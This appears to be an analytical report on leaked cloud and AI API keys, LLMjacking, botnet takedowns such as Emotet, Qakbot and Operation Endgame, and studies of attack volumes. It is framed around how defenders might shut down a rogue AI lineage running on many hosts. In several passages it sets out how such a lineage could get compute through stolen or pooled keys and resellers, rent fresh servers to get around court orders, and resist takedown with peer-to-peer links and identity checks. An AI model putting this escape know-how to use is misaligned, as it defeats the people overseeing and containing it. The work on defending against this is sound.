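Other providers vary in how they handle exposed keys. The KeyDrop project, which looks for exposed keys on the web, reports them automatically to Google, OpenAI and Stripe, but Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* says other major issuers make this harder. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked secrets, found working PyPI credentials on GitHub in 2026 even though an automatic system was supposed to detect and revoke them.

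### Thieves and researchers

Many people who try a planted key may mean no harm. Pack also put a key on GitHub, in a project whose name any researcher would recognise as a test. Alerts began within minutes, and almost all came from one company.

Codatus attributed 126 of the 139 outside uses of its keys to one operation working from two addresses. That operation only checked that the keys worked, and kept checking for a day. Another eight uses came from a machine that checked each key once with TruffleHog, a free program that finds leaked secrets. Only one visitor went further, using the other five requests to list what the account contained. It touched two of the 75 projects.

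A check on whether a key works looks much the same in the log whoever sends it. Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, ran such checks on 10,616 leaked keys in August 2026 for *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), and began notifying the owners it could identify. Counting addresses does not help to tell the groups of senders apart. Comparitech saw requests from 547 addresses, but attributed the number to attackers who sent each request through a different relay.

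First-use times therefore show how soon anybody tried a key, and the first harmful use may come later. Evidence of theft is much stronger when someone used the key to try to spend the owner's money, as the miners Unit 42 observed did.

### Stolen access to AI models

Thieves used to want cloud keys mainly to mine cryptocurrency and send spam. They now also want them to run the AI models available through the same accounts. *LLMjacking in the Wild* (Cabra) describes how the security company Entro deliberately leaked AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit in early 2025. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. Intruders looked up the account's spending and available models, then made hundreds of attempts to run the models. All of them failed because Entro had blocked the models.

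By 2026 some thieves were trying to run AI models as soon as they had stolen cloud keys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that gave 17 sets of AWS credentials to a machine in Tokyo on 29 August. Within ten seconds the thief tried to run Amazon's cheapest model. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, also after ten seconds. The thieves also searched for keys issued by AI companies.

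Most of the losses can come weeks after attackers first try a key. In 2024 the security company Permiso planted a key that gave access to working models. Attackers tried it within minutes, according to SC Media, but heavy use began about 40 days later, when the system processed more than 75,000 prompts. Revoking that key after a week would not have prevented the first use, but it would have prevented most of the cost. The damage from METR's stolen key also occurred over three weeks.

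Other thieves leave defenders less time. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated a real break-in that began with credentials in publicly readable storage. The intruder quickly gained broader permissions, ran the victim's AI models, and started GPU machines to train a model. An AI lineage would need that kind of hardware to modify its own weights.

A lineage might not have to steal keys itself. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who offer cheap access to AI models by pooling many keys. They get the access through methods such as abusing free trials and sometimes using stolen payment cards. Their software spreads requests across the pool, so cancelling one key might not interrupt a customer. An agent that bought from a reseller, unlike the one in the opening example, could keep going until the provider had found most of the pool.

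GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Keys from newer AI companies are more likely to get past GitHub's checks, which have to be updated for each new format. The planted-key tests above all used Amazon keys, so none of them measured how quickly an AI company cancels a key it issued, or how long a key like METR's would keep working if its owner noticed nothing.

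### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian retests secrets that worked when it first found them on GitHub. These secrets include many kinds of passwords and keys, not just those for cloud accounts.

| Year of leak | Still working in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

More than half of the 2022 secrets still worked, so their median life is over three years. Owners who revoke a secret seem to do it early. Almost a quarter of the 2025 secrets had stopped working by January 2026. But when GitGuardian tested the same 2022 secrets twice, it found that the share still working fell only from nearly 70% to just over 64% during 2025. At that rate, halving the number that remain would take more than seven years.

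These percentages overstate the share of all leaked secrets that still work, because the group excludes any that a provider cancelled before GitGuardian's first check. Truffle Security's sample has the same limitation, because it contains only AWS keys that worked when the company's scanners found them between August 2022 and August 2026. On 10 August 2026, 88% of those keys still worked.

Truffle Security found that AWS had quarantined 929 of the 7,590 working user keys it examined, or 12%. The true share may be higher, because Truffle could list the policies attached to only 1,157 of the users. Quarantine restricts a key to protect the account until the owner revokes it. But 112 of the keys had a version of the quarantine policy that AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left them in place for about three years after AWS flagged them.

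GitGuardian and Truffle Security give different reasons why owners leave leaked keys working. GitGuardian says keys are hard to replace because a company may have copied one key into dozens of programs, and replacing it could break any of them. Truffle Security found that the typical account behind a leaked key spent three cents in July 2026, which suggests an experiment that its owner has forgotten. Each explanation is probably right for some of the keys. Fifty of the accounts spent more than $1,000 that month, and 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account.

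A forgotten account may suit an intruder better than a busy one. Truffle Security found that only 9.5% of the accounts whose budget settings it could read had any alert for unexpected spending, so an owner might not notice misuse until the bill arrives.

Even an owner who knows about a leak and takes it seriously can need days to cancel the leaked keys. In May 2026 GitGuardian found that a contractor for CISA, the agency behind the three-day patching rule, had published administrative keys to three of the agency's AWS servers in a personal GitHub project. CISA said it reacted within moments of hearing about the leak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Details Incident Response to Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys*. But CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the keys, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported, and blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections to others. A week after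 GitGuardian's warning, CISA had not replaced some of the other leaked credentials.

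## Case histories of botnet takedowns: preparation and return

A botnet can depend on hundreds of servers in dozens of countries, and its operators can replace servers that police remove one at a time. Police and security companies therefore try to disable most of a botnet at once, in a coordinated takedown. These takedowns are the closest precedent for stopping a rogue AI lineage with copies on many hosts. The seizures take hours or days, but preparation took about two to nine years in the cases where the starting date is known.

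### Years of preparation, days of action

Avalanche was a set of servers that 20 botnets shared, according to *"Avalanche" botnet infrastructure*, a background page from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. German investigators began investigating it in 2012, after a wave of ransomware. *Operation Avalanche* (2017) describes the next four years. It comes from Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together.

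Investigators first have to find the servers. Avalanche kept changing the internet addresses behind its domain names, so blocking one address achieved little. Investigators and private partners analysed more than 130 terabytes of captured data to work out how its servers were connected. Police in Europe and North America took nearly two years to map Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee, according to the UK National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021).

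Prosecutors then need legal authority in each country that has a server or domain name to seize. In the Avalanche case, some officials raised concerns about sovereignty. Others doubted that their law allowed them to seize "unborn" domains, apparently names that the malware would use later but that nobody had registered yet. Eurojust's expert pointed out that the names would exist by the day of the action. Eurojust also helped draft the formal requests between countries.

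Courts can act quickly once a case is ready. US judges signed the warrants against the Qakbot botnet on 21 and 23 August 2023, according to the Justice Department, and the operation became public on 29 August. Those dates do not show how long prosecutors took to prepare the applications.

Identifying the criminals can delay a takedown. The authorities first planned to act against Avalanche in 2015, then postponed until late 2016 to work out who ran it. They therefore spent some of the four years preparing arrests. Defenders facing an AI lineage with no human operator could skip this step, although they would still have to find its servers.

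The action took place on 30 November 2016, in 30 countries. INTERPOL's *'Avalanche' network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) reports that police arrested five people and searched 37 premises, and that the partners seized, blocked or redirected more than 800,000 domain names. Police also seized 39 servers, and another 221 went offline after hosting companies received abuse notifications. So about 85% of the 260 servers went offline because a host acted on a notice, although hosts probably take a notice more seriously when it comes with an international police operation.

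Acting everywhere at once keeps a botnet's operators from moving to servers that police have not reached. During the Qakbot operation, British police shut down servers in the UK, and partners elsewhere kept the operators locked out while the FBI took control, according to ITPro's *Qakbot forced offline, but history suggests it probably won't be forever*.

After a seizure, infected computers still carry the malware and keep trying to contact its operators. Defenders can redirect this traffic to their own servers, which is called sinkholing. Police went further with Emotet by replacing the malware on its servers with a file they had written, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Infected computers downloaded the file in a routine update and could no longer reach the operators. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

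The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers. According to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers and instructed the infected computers to download an uninstaller. A computer can receive such an instruction within hours if it is switched on, but otherwise not until somebody starts it.

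### Several starting dates for one investigation

Agencies give different starting dates for the Emotet investigation. German police had been investigating Emotet since August 2018, 29 months before the action on 26 January 2021, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). The British figure of nearly two years covers only the mapping. An FBI official traced the American investigation to a school system in North Carolina that asked for help after an infection in 2017, which would mean the investigation lasted more than three years.

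Police could have acted faster in each of these cases. Investigators have other cases, and may keep watching a botnet to learn more from it. The FBI's list of Emotet victims includes infections up to 17 January 2021, so foreign police probably had access to some of the servers more than a week before closing them. Nobody has run a takedown as an emergency with every agency's full attention, so the lead times for criminal botnets probably overstate how long a takedown of a dangerous AI would take.

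### What counts as a return

The rebound interval, the time from a takedown to the operation's return, is just as uncertain. At 9:26 p.m. on 14 November 2021, researchers watching computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, saw it try to install a program apparently compiled only 36 minutes earlier. cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021) identifies the program as Emotet. Emotet started sending spam again the next day, according to Unit 42.

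That was 292 days after the takedown. The German security company G DATA (2021) concluded that the police had apparently destroyed the old botnet for good and that the new Emotet was relying on TrickBot's infrastructure. The new program listed 20 servers to contact. Police had taken down at least 700, though that count included servers with other functions. According to ITPro, Emotet again became one of the most widespread kinds of malware over the following year, after another break, this time of four months.

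Qakbot's return has an even wider range of possible dates. Microsoft saw the first new Qakbot campaign, a small one aimed at hotels and similar businesses, on 11 December 2023, 104 days after the announcement, according to Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector*. But Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company, linked the same criminals to a phishing operation that began in early August and continued through the takedown. Talos believes the FBI had not affected the servers the criminals used to send emails.

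| Meaning of "return" | Emotet | Qakbot |
|---|---|---|
| Operators commit crimes again | Not established | No break |
| New malware or a new campaign appears | 292 days | 104 days |
| Operators regain the old infected machines | Apparently never | Not established |
| Attacks reach something like their former level | During the following year | Not established |

Sources differ on how quickly TrickBot returned after Microsoft acted against it in October 2020. Dark Reading's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary* reports that the operators began to revive it within a few weeks, while SiliconANGLE (2021) dates its return to July 2021. Both could be right if the operators started rebuilding at the earlier date and had a working botnet by the later one.

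Botnets also go quiet without a takedown. Emotet stopped and restarted in 2020, before the police acted, and the Necurs botnet also went quiet and returned before its takedown. Some of the silence after a takedown might therefore have happened anyway.

The earliest of these events would probably matter most for an AI lineage, because a surviving copy could begin rebuilding long before anyone noticed new attacks.

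### Operation Endgame

The best-documented attempt to deal with returning botnets is Operation Endgame, a series of takedowns by police and prosecutors from a group of mostly European and North American countries. According to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024), the investigations had been under way since the Emotet takedown in January 2021. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) dates the cooperation from 2022 instead, and its *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) dates the EU agencies' support from 2024. Preparation for the first phase therefore took up to 40 months, but these statements don't establish a precise lead time.

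The targets are mostly "droppers", which install other malware, and "infostealers", which collect passwords.

| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, Pikabot, Bumblebee, TrickBot | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, DanaBot, Latrodectus, WarmCookie | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
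| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | None reported |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | Action aimed at Gootloader's main suspect |

The gaps between phases were 12, 6, 7 and 5 months. A standing coalition can evidently strike much more often than once every few years, because it does not have to find partners and agree on procedures each time. The investigations overlap, so the gaps do not measure how long each operation took to prepare. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) cites US Justice Department figures indicating that Gootloader had been causing losses since 2018.

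Better tools may also help. *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten* (Schurter, 2026) reports that investigators used AI to help disable more than 200 servers in June 2026.

Some targets came back between phases. The coalition acted against Bumblebee in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Spamhaus' *Botnets disrupted worldwide...Operation Endgame is BACK!* (2025). Operation Endgame's own news page, *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, describes the 2025 targets as including successor groups that re-emerged after the first takedowns. Latrodectus looks like a successor to IcedID because it resembles it, but researchers first saw Latrodectus in 2023, before police acted against IcedID. It may have been a planned replacement that the takedown made more useful.

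Microsoft and the US Justice Department disrupted Lumma, another infostealer, in the same week of May 2025 as Endgame's second phase. The security company Trend Micro found that by July Lumma was targeting about as many accounts as before. DanaBot took longer to return. The security company Zscaler reported a new version in November, about six months after the takedown.

After the June 2026 takedown of StealC, Dutch police kept watching for new servers and removing them. Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports 102 servers taken down by 12 November, 80 of them by the Dutch police. If all 102 appeared after the June action, police removed about five a week.

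Stopping an AI lineage would require something closer to this continuous removal, because copies could keep appearing after the first action. Its success would depend on how long each new server worked before police closed it, which police have not published. Five removals a week could mean that StealC's operators lost every server within hours, or that they had dozens running throughout.

### A botnet with no central server

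Emotet and Qakbot had command-and-control servers that police could take over. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that began in 2003, let infected computers pass instructions directly to each other, so seizing any one machine left the rest connected. The security company CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted Sality on 31 August 2026, when more than 15,000 computers were still infected.

CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company inserted its own machines into a peer-to-peer botnet. Each infected computer kept a short list of "super peers", infected machines that were reachable from the internet and relayed messages to the rest. Every 40 minutes, it checked whether they were still online, and it eventually dropped any that did not answer. CrowdStrike interfered with these checks so that infected computers dropped the genuine super peers, then filled the empty places with its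 own machines. It started with the super peers' own lists. Most other infected computers were behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to make contact.

The method worked because Sality accepted any machine that answered correctly and had no way to check who ran the machine. The operator couldn't easily fix this because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

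The operation cut the operator off from the infected computers but did not clean them, and malware that Sality had already installed kept running. Sality's programs checked that new files carried the operator's cryptographic signature, which is probably why CrowdStrike did not send out an uninstaller, as the FBI had done with Qakbot. Police in four countries also acted against domains from which infected machines could have fetched new malware.

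Europol, the EU's police agency, traced the work against Sality back to 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. That is about nine years, compared with just over four for Avalanche and two or three for Emotet. Part of the difference comes from Sality's peer-to-peer design. Europol said that removing parts of such a network does not necessarily bring down the rest, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet*. A CrowdStrike researcher called the Sality operation the company's most complex botnet takeover.

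Police also had much less reason to hurry with Sality, which may explain part of it. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's main payload of recent years stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency, while the Justice Department put the damage from Emotet at hundreds of millions of dollars.

CrowdStrike concludes that peer-to-peer design does not make a botnet invincible. It had already manipulated peer lists in the same way against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. But the method depends on weaknesses that the operator cannot repair. AI agents that communicated directly with each other would also have no central server to seize, and they might be able to rewrite their own software and require each copy to prove its identity. The Sality case is therefore weak evidence that defenders could break up such a network.

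### Ten cases and the effect of arrests

In the table, "not established" means that the agencies' statements do not give a date. The Bumblebee row covers the first phase of Endgame.

| Case | Investigation began | Action | Arrests with the action | First credible sign of return | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 2012 | 30 November 2016 | 5 | None established | Eurojust, INTERPOL |
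| Necurs | Not established | March 2020 | None reported | None established | Dark Reading |
| TrickBot | Not established | October 2020 | None reported | Within weeks, or July 2021 | Dark Reading, SiliconANGLE |
| Emotet | August 2018 | 26 January 2021 | None announced | 14 November 2021 | BornCity, cyber.wtf |
| Qakbot | Not established | Announced 29 August 2023 | None | 11 December 2023 | Justice Department, Help Net Security |
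| Bumblebee | 2021 or 2022 | May 2024 | 4 across the operation | Active again by May 2025 | Eurojust, Spamhaus |
| DanaBot | Not established | 19–22 May 2025 | Warrants only | November 2025 | Spamhaus, Zscaler |
| Lumma | Not established | 21 May 2025 | None reported | By July 2025 | Trend Micro |
| StealC | Not established | 15–19 June 2026 | None reported | New servers by 12 November 2026 | Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), Politie |
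| Sality | 2017 | 31 August 2026 | None | None established | CrowdStrike, CyberScoop |

Max Gannon, an analyst at the security company Cofense, told ITPro in 2023 that arrests are the most common reason criminals stop, at least for a while. Nobody had been arrested over Qakbot, so Gannon did not believe that its operators were finished. But their infrastructure was so badly damaged that Gannon expected them either to take a very long time to return or to move to other botnets.

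The table gives this view little statistical support. Sality's takedown is too recent to judge, which leaves nine cases. Two came with arrests (Avalanche and Bumblebee), and two apparently lasted (Avalanche and Necurs). If arrests made no difference and every pair of the nine was equally likely to be the pair that lasted, there would still be a 42% chance that at least one of the lasting takedowns came with arrests.

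This count depends on doubtful classifications. The four people arrested in May 2024 may have had nothing to do with Bumblebee. Police spent more than four years on Avalanche and postponed the action to find the suspects, so thorough preparation could explain the result just as well as the arrests do. Groups whose members live where police can reach them may also be less able to recover, regardless of arrests.

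The sample is also biased towards famous botnets, and a botnet that returns gets more news coverage than one that stays down. This would make takedowns look less durable than they are. A botnet can also return under a new name without being recognised, which would have the opposite effect. The ten cases show that returns within a year are common among well-known botnets, but they are too few to estimate how much arrests or peer-to-peer control affect the odds of a return.

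The later actions of individual suspects are better evidence that arrests matter. Eurojust reports that Emotet's operators had created the newer botnets targeted in Endgame's first phase, and some of the people arrested in May 2024 had helped run Emotet, whose servers police had seized more than three years earlier. The Justice Department alleges that after Qakbot's leader, named in the indictment as Gallyamov, lost the botnet, his group switched to flooding companies with spam and then tricking employees into giving them access to computers, most recently in January 2025.

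According to Spamhaus, Qakbot and TrickBot were inactive by May 2025, so both takedowns would count as successes if judged by whether the botnet was still active. But people behind Qakbot were still committing crimes, so its takedown would look less successful if judged by whether they had stopped.

Arrests can come before a seizure, after it, or not at all. Greek authorities arrested VenomRAT's main suspect a week before the coalition seized its servers in November 2025. SmokeLoader's customers faced arrests and searches in 2025 because police had found their details in a database seized the year before, ITPro reports in *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in 'Operation Endgame' follow-up sting*. No one has been arrested over Sality, whose operator remains unidentified and might try to rebuild it, according to Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets,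 finally gets disrupted*.

### Are takedowns worth repeating?

Emotet's return led some security experts to ask whether takedowns were worth the effort. David Monnier of the security company Team Cymru compared takedowns to the film *Groundhog Day*, where the same day keeps repeating. According to Dark Reading, the underlying problem is that police can disrupt servers while the people behind them remain free in countries that protect them.

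Supporters of takedowns reply that even a temporary effect is useful. Michael DeBolt of the security company Intel 471 argued that each takedown forces criminals to spend time, money and effort. CPO Magazine quotes a similar argument that, after Endgame's November 2025 phase, criminals rebuilding 1,025 servers were not spending those resources on new attacks.

The evidence that takedowns delay botnets is fairly strong. Emotet accounted for 7% of attacks on organisations worldwide when police took it down, and it did not return for almost ten months. How much harm this prevented depends on whether other malware took its place. Studies of attack volumes can test that better than case histories.

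The argument from the cost of servers is weaker. Emotet's operators spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over two years, according to the National Crime Agency, while moving $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform. They could easily have afforded to replace the servers. Losing their money would probably have hurt them more than losing the servers. In the Qakbot case, authorities seized $8.6 million, about 15% of the $58 million victims had paid since October 2021.

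Monnier suggests that takedowns are worthwhile if they become quicker for defenders to carry out and slower for attackers to recover from. The Emotet takedown does badly by this standard, because German investigators worked for 29 months and the botnet was gone for less than ten. But that comparison counts the whole investigation toward one takedown, and the same work also led to Endgame. If each new phase takes only a few extra months, repeated takedowns could keep a botnet offline for much of the time even if none of them is final.

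Takedowns can also make criminals distrust each other. SmokeLoader's customers learned that its seller had kept a record of them and that police now had it, which gives them a reason to be wary of other sellers. We don't know how many buyers this has put off. This distrust would hinder a rogue AI lineage only if the lineage depended on the same markets, for example to buy stolen passwords or rent servers from a bulletproof host.

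## Attack volumes before and after takedowns

A takedown can keep a botnet offline for months without reducing attacks overall, because its customers may move to another botnet. To test whether a takedown reduced harm, researchers count attacks from all sources before and after it. They often use an interrupted time series. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends this method for health interventions that begin at a clearly defined time.

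### Forecasting attacks without a takedown

The method uses earlier data to forecast what would have happened without the takedown, then compares the forecast with what did happen. For example, weekly attacks might normally fall from 1,000 to 800 over Christmas. If police seize attack websites in mid-December and attacks fall to 600, the takedown reduced them by 25% from the forecast of 800, not by 40% from 1,000.

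In practice, researchers fit the forecast and the effect together. A simplified version of the equation is

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + bt + s + cD,

where a is the starting level, b is the trend, s adjusts for the time of year, and D is 1 in the weeks when the takedown may have had an effect and 0 in all others. The effect is c. Attacks in those weeks are e^c times the forecast, so a c of −0.5 means 39% fewer attacks.

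The seasonal adjustment is reliable only if the data cover several years. Displacement is a separate problem, because if criminals switch to a kind of attack that the data leave out, the count falls but victims are no better off.

### The booter seizures

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt school exams or knock opponents out of online games.

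On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 names from 11 booters, nine of which had lost names in December. Police also made arrests, and Britain's National Crime Agency ran fake booters that warned anyone who signed up. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the seizures, arrests and fake sites.

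After the first wave of takedowns, 25 of the 48 booters came back, in a median of 19 hours. The other 23 never returned, so the median for all 48 is about as long as the slowest of the 25 returns. After the second wave, all 11 came back, in a median of 42 hours. The median time from registering a new domain name to having a working site fell from eight hours to two, so most of the delay in the second wave seems to have come before operators registered a new name.

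The new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the seized ones. To see whether attacks fell as well, Vu and colleagues used four sources covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two of them, Hopscotch and AmpPot, are networks of decoy servers. They detect attacks in which someone sends many servers small requests that appear to come from the victim's address, so that the servers' larger replies flood the victim. These attacks use the internet protocol UDP, and booters launch many of them. The third source was customer alerts from NETSCOUT, a network security company, which also cover attacks over another protocol, TCP. The fourth was the attack totals that booters advertise, which the researchers collected from 207 sites every Monday.

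The table converts the study's regression coefficients into percentages. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | First wave, modelled | Second wave, modelled | Christmas 2021, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | +27%* | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −33%* | +24%* |
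| NETSCOUT, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | +3%* | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1%* | +3%* | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | 0%* | −9%* |

The booters' attack totals are more than 100 times NETSCOUT's, so they are useful mainly for showing changes. NETSCOUT's TCP count did not rise, so there is no sign that customers switched to TCP attacks.

Vu and colleagues report that the first wave of seizures cut attacks by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. By February 2023, Hopscotch recorded more attacks than before the seizures. Two large booters, which accounted for over half of self-reported attacks, survived both waves but did not grow unusually fast. The recovery came from many smaller services, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper.

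The second wave had no significant effect in any source. The decoy data are only weak evidence of no effect, because AmpPot's result is compatible with anything from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. NETSCOUT's UDP count and the booters' totals vary less and make a fall of much more than 10% unlikely.

Attack traffic also fell only temporarily after an earlier takedown, the FBI's seizure of 15 booter sites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found this in traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers.

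### The Christmas problem

The last column of the table is a reason to doubt the size of the drop. There was no comparable takedown at Christmas 2021, but attacks in the Hopscotch and NETSCOUT UDP data fell by about as much as they did after the first wave. AmpPot and the booters' totals showed a significant drop only in 2022, so the seizures probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may be an upper bound that includes the effect of Christmas.

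More elaborate statistics would not solve this, because the data cover only two Christmases. One of them followed the seizures, which leaves one normal Christmas for comparison.

The researchers also chose which weeks to count as affected partly by testing which start and end dates best fitted the data. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say it is essential to propose the form of the effect in advance, because choosing it afterwards can make chance variation look like an effect. The six-week figure is therefore approximate, although attacks took about as long to recover in 2018.

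A comparison group would give stronger evidence. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier study that had one. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency ran Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during that period, while attacks on other countries kept rising. A seasonal lull or a worldwide change in the market would probably have affected the other countries too. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

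### Malware downloads in 2015 and 2016

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows how criminals changed their methods after takedowns. It uses download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year from 1 October 2015. It follows three kinds of malware, each of which the authorities acted against that autumn, directly or through a partner.

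From 9 October, the authorities spent about 60 days redirecting the traffic of Dridex, malware that stole banking passwords, to servers they controlled. During that time Dridex's operators used more and more servers to deliver the malware, and the number did not start to fall steadily until March. The operators may have been retaliating or moving to backup servers. The servers whose traffic was redirected may also have been separate from the ones that delivered the malware, in which case the action would not have interfered with downloads.

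Upatre installed other malware, mainly Dyre, which also stole banking passwords. After arrests and seizures aimed at Dyre's operators in Moscow in November, Upatre's use of servers fell for several weeks. It had mostly spread through email services, but from April it relied heavily on a file-sharing site and on Russian domain names that software had probably generated. The number of domain names rose while the number of internet addresses behind them kept falling, so whether Upatre recovered depends on which is counted.

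The third, Dorkbot, briefly used fewer servers after a takedown in December, but the number of downloads hardly changed. It had been rotating between servers in different countries before the takedown, so its later moves may not have been a response to it.

These results are better evidence of what the criminals did than of what the takedowns achieved. The records cover only two days before the Dridex action, far too few for a forecast, and police had already arrested one of Dridex's operators that August.

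Ife and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues, who modelled the spam coming from individual internet providers. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but the effects of those that included seizures tended to last longest. Edwards and colleagues also found that a takedown in one region could reduce crime in some other regions and increase it in others. A count limited to one country could therefore overstate or understate the total effect.

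### Cobalt Strike's return

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that security testers use to imitate an intruder. Criminals use pirated copies to control computers they have broken into. In March 2023, Microsoft, Fortra (which owns Cobalt Strike) and a health-sector security group used a US court order to act against servers running pirated copies.

The number of Cobalt Strike servers fell noticeably but returned to its original range "within a few weeks", according to Recorded Future's *2023 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Takedowns Show Progress, But Fight Against Cybercrime Not Over* gives the time as one month. The order covered only the addresses and domain names it listed, so criminals could set up new servers. An AI agent able to rent servers could get around such an order in the same way.

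Recorded Future, a company that tracks malicious servers, often cannot tell criminals' servers from those of licensed testers, so its count includes both. Because the order did not affect the testers' servers, criminal use probably fell by a larger percentage than the total.

Fortra reports a much better result, an 80% fall in the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen each day, according to ITPro. Fortra has a commercial interest in this figure, but it tries to measure only pirated copies. Counts by Spamhaus give the figure mixed support. Spamhaus' *Botnet threat Jan to June 2026* (2026) reports a 41% decline in Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2024, but there were still thousands of new ones in each half of 2025.

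### Spamhaus counts for 2025 and 2026

Spamhaus counts newly observed command-and-control servers, which criminals use to control infected machines. The table combines its *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025), *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026) and *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026). Sliver is a free security-testing tool that criminals use much as they use Cobalt Strike.

| Period | All control servers | Cobalt Strike | Sliver |
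|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13,720 | 3,737 | 495 |
| January–June 2025 | 17,258 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 21,425 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 14,952 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

In early 2026, the Cobalt Strike server count fell by 2,341 and the Sliver count rose by 1,104. Some criminals may have switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver, but even if every additional Sliver server replaced a Cobalt Strike server, that would explain less than half of the fall. Sliver had also been growing while Cobalt Strike was still growing. Spamhaus does not say whether disruption or a change of tactics caused the fall.

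A single operation can also distort these counts. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes 119 servers on one network on 6 December 2025. Nearly all were gone two days later, when a similar number appeared on another network. The first network had 407 on 15 December and none a week later.

Successful takedowns can raise the Spamhaus count, because criminals who lose servers have to set up new ones. Recorded Future found that servers for ShadowPad, malware used by Chinese state-sponsored groups, stayed active for 13 days on average in 2023. At that rate, a group that always kept one server online would go through about 14 in half a year, or about 28 if defenders closed them twice as fast.

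Half-yearly counts are also too coarse to show a drop that lasts six weeks. Spamhaus credits Operation Endgame's May 2025 action with removing Latrodectus and DanaBot from its list of the 20 most common malware families in the first half of that year. But the action began more than three-quarters of the way through that period. If both families had been adding servers at a steady rate, the takedown could have cut their half-year counts by only about a quarter. Latrodectus was back on the list in the second half of the year, with 370 servers.

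### Where totals and single cases disagree

A count of all attacks includes renamed successors and criminals whom the police never targeted, so it can make a takedown look less successful than the targeted group's own history does. Emotet disappeared for almost ten months, but Greig, citing Recorded Future, wrote in The Record that botnet activity increased after the takedown. Other criminals may have taken over Emotet's business, or activity may have been rising anyway. Without a forecast, it is impossible to tell whether the increase would have been larger if police had left Emotet alone.

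The two kinds of evidence also conflict over the first wave of booter seizures. Nearly half of the booters closed permanently and the rest lost most of their visitors, yet attacks recovered within about six weeks. The total number of attacks matters more to victims, but operators' messages can sometimes explain why they left, which attack totals cannot. The day after the seizures, one operator wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable because more police action was coming.

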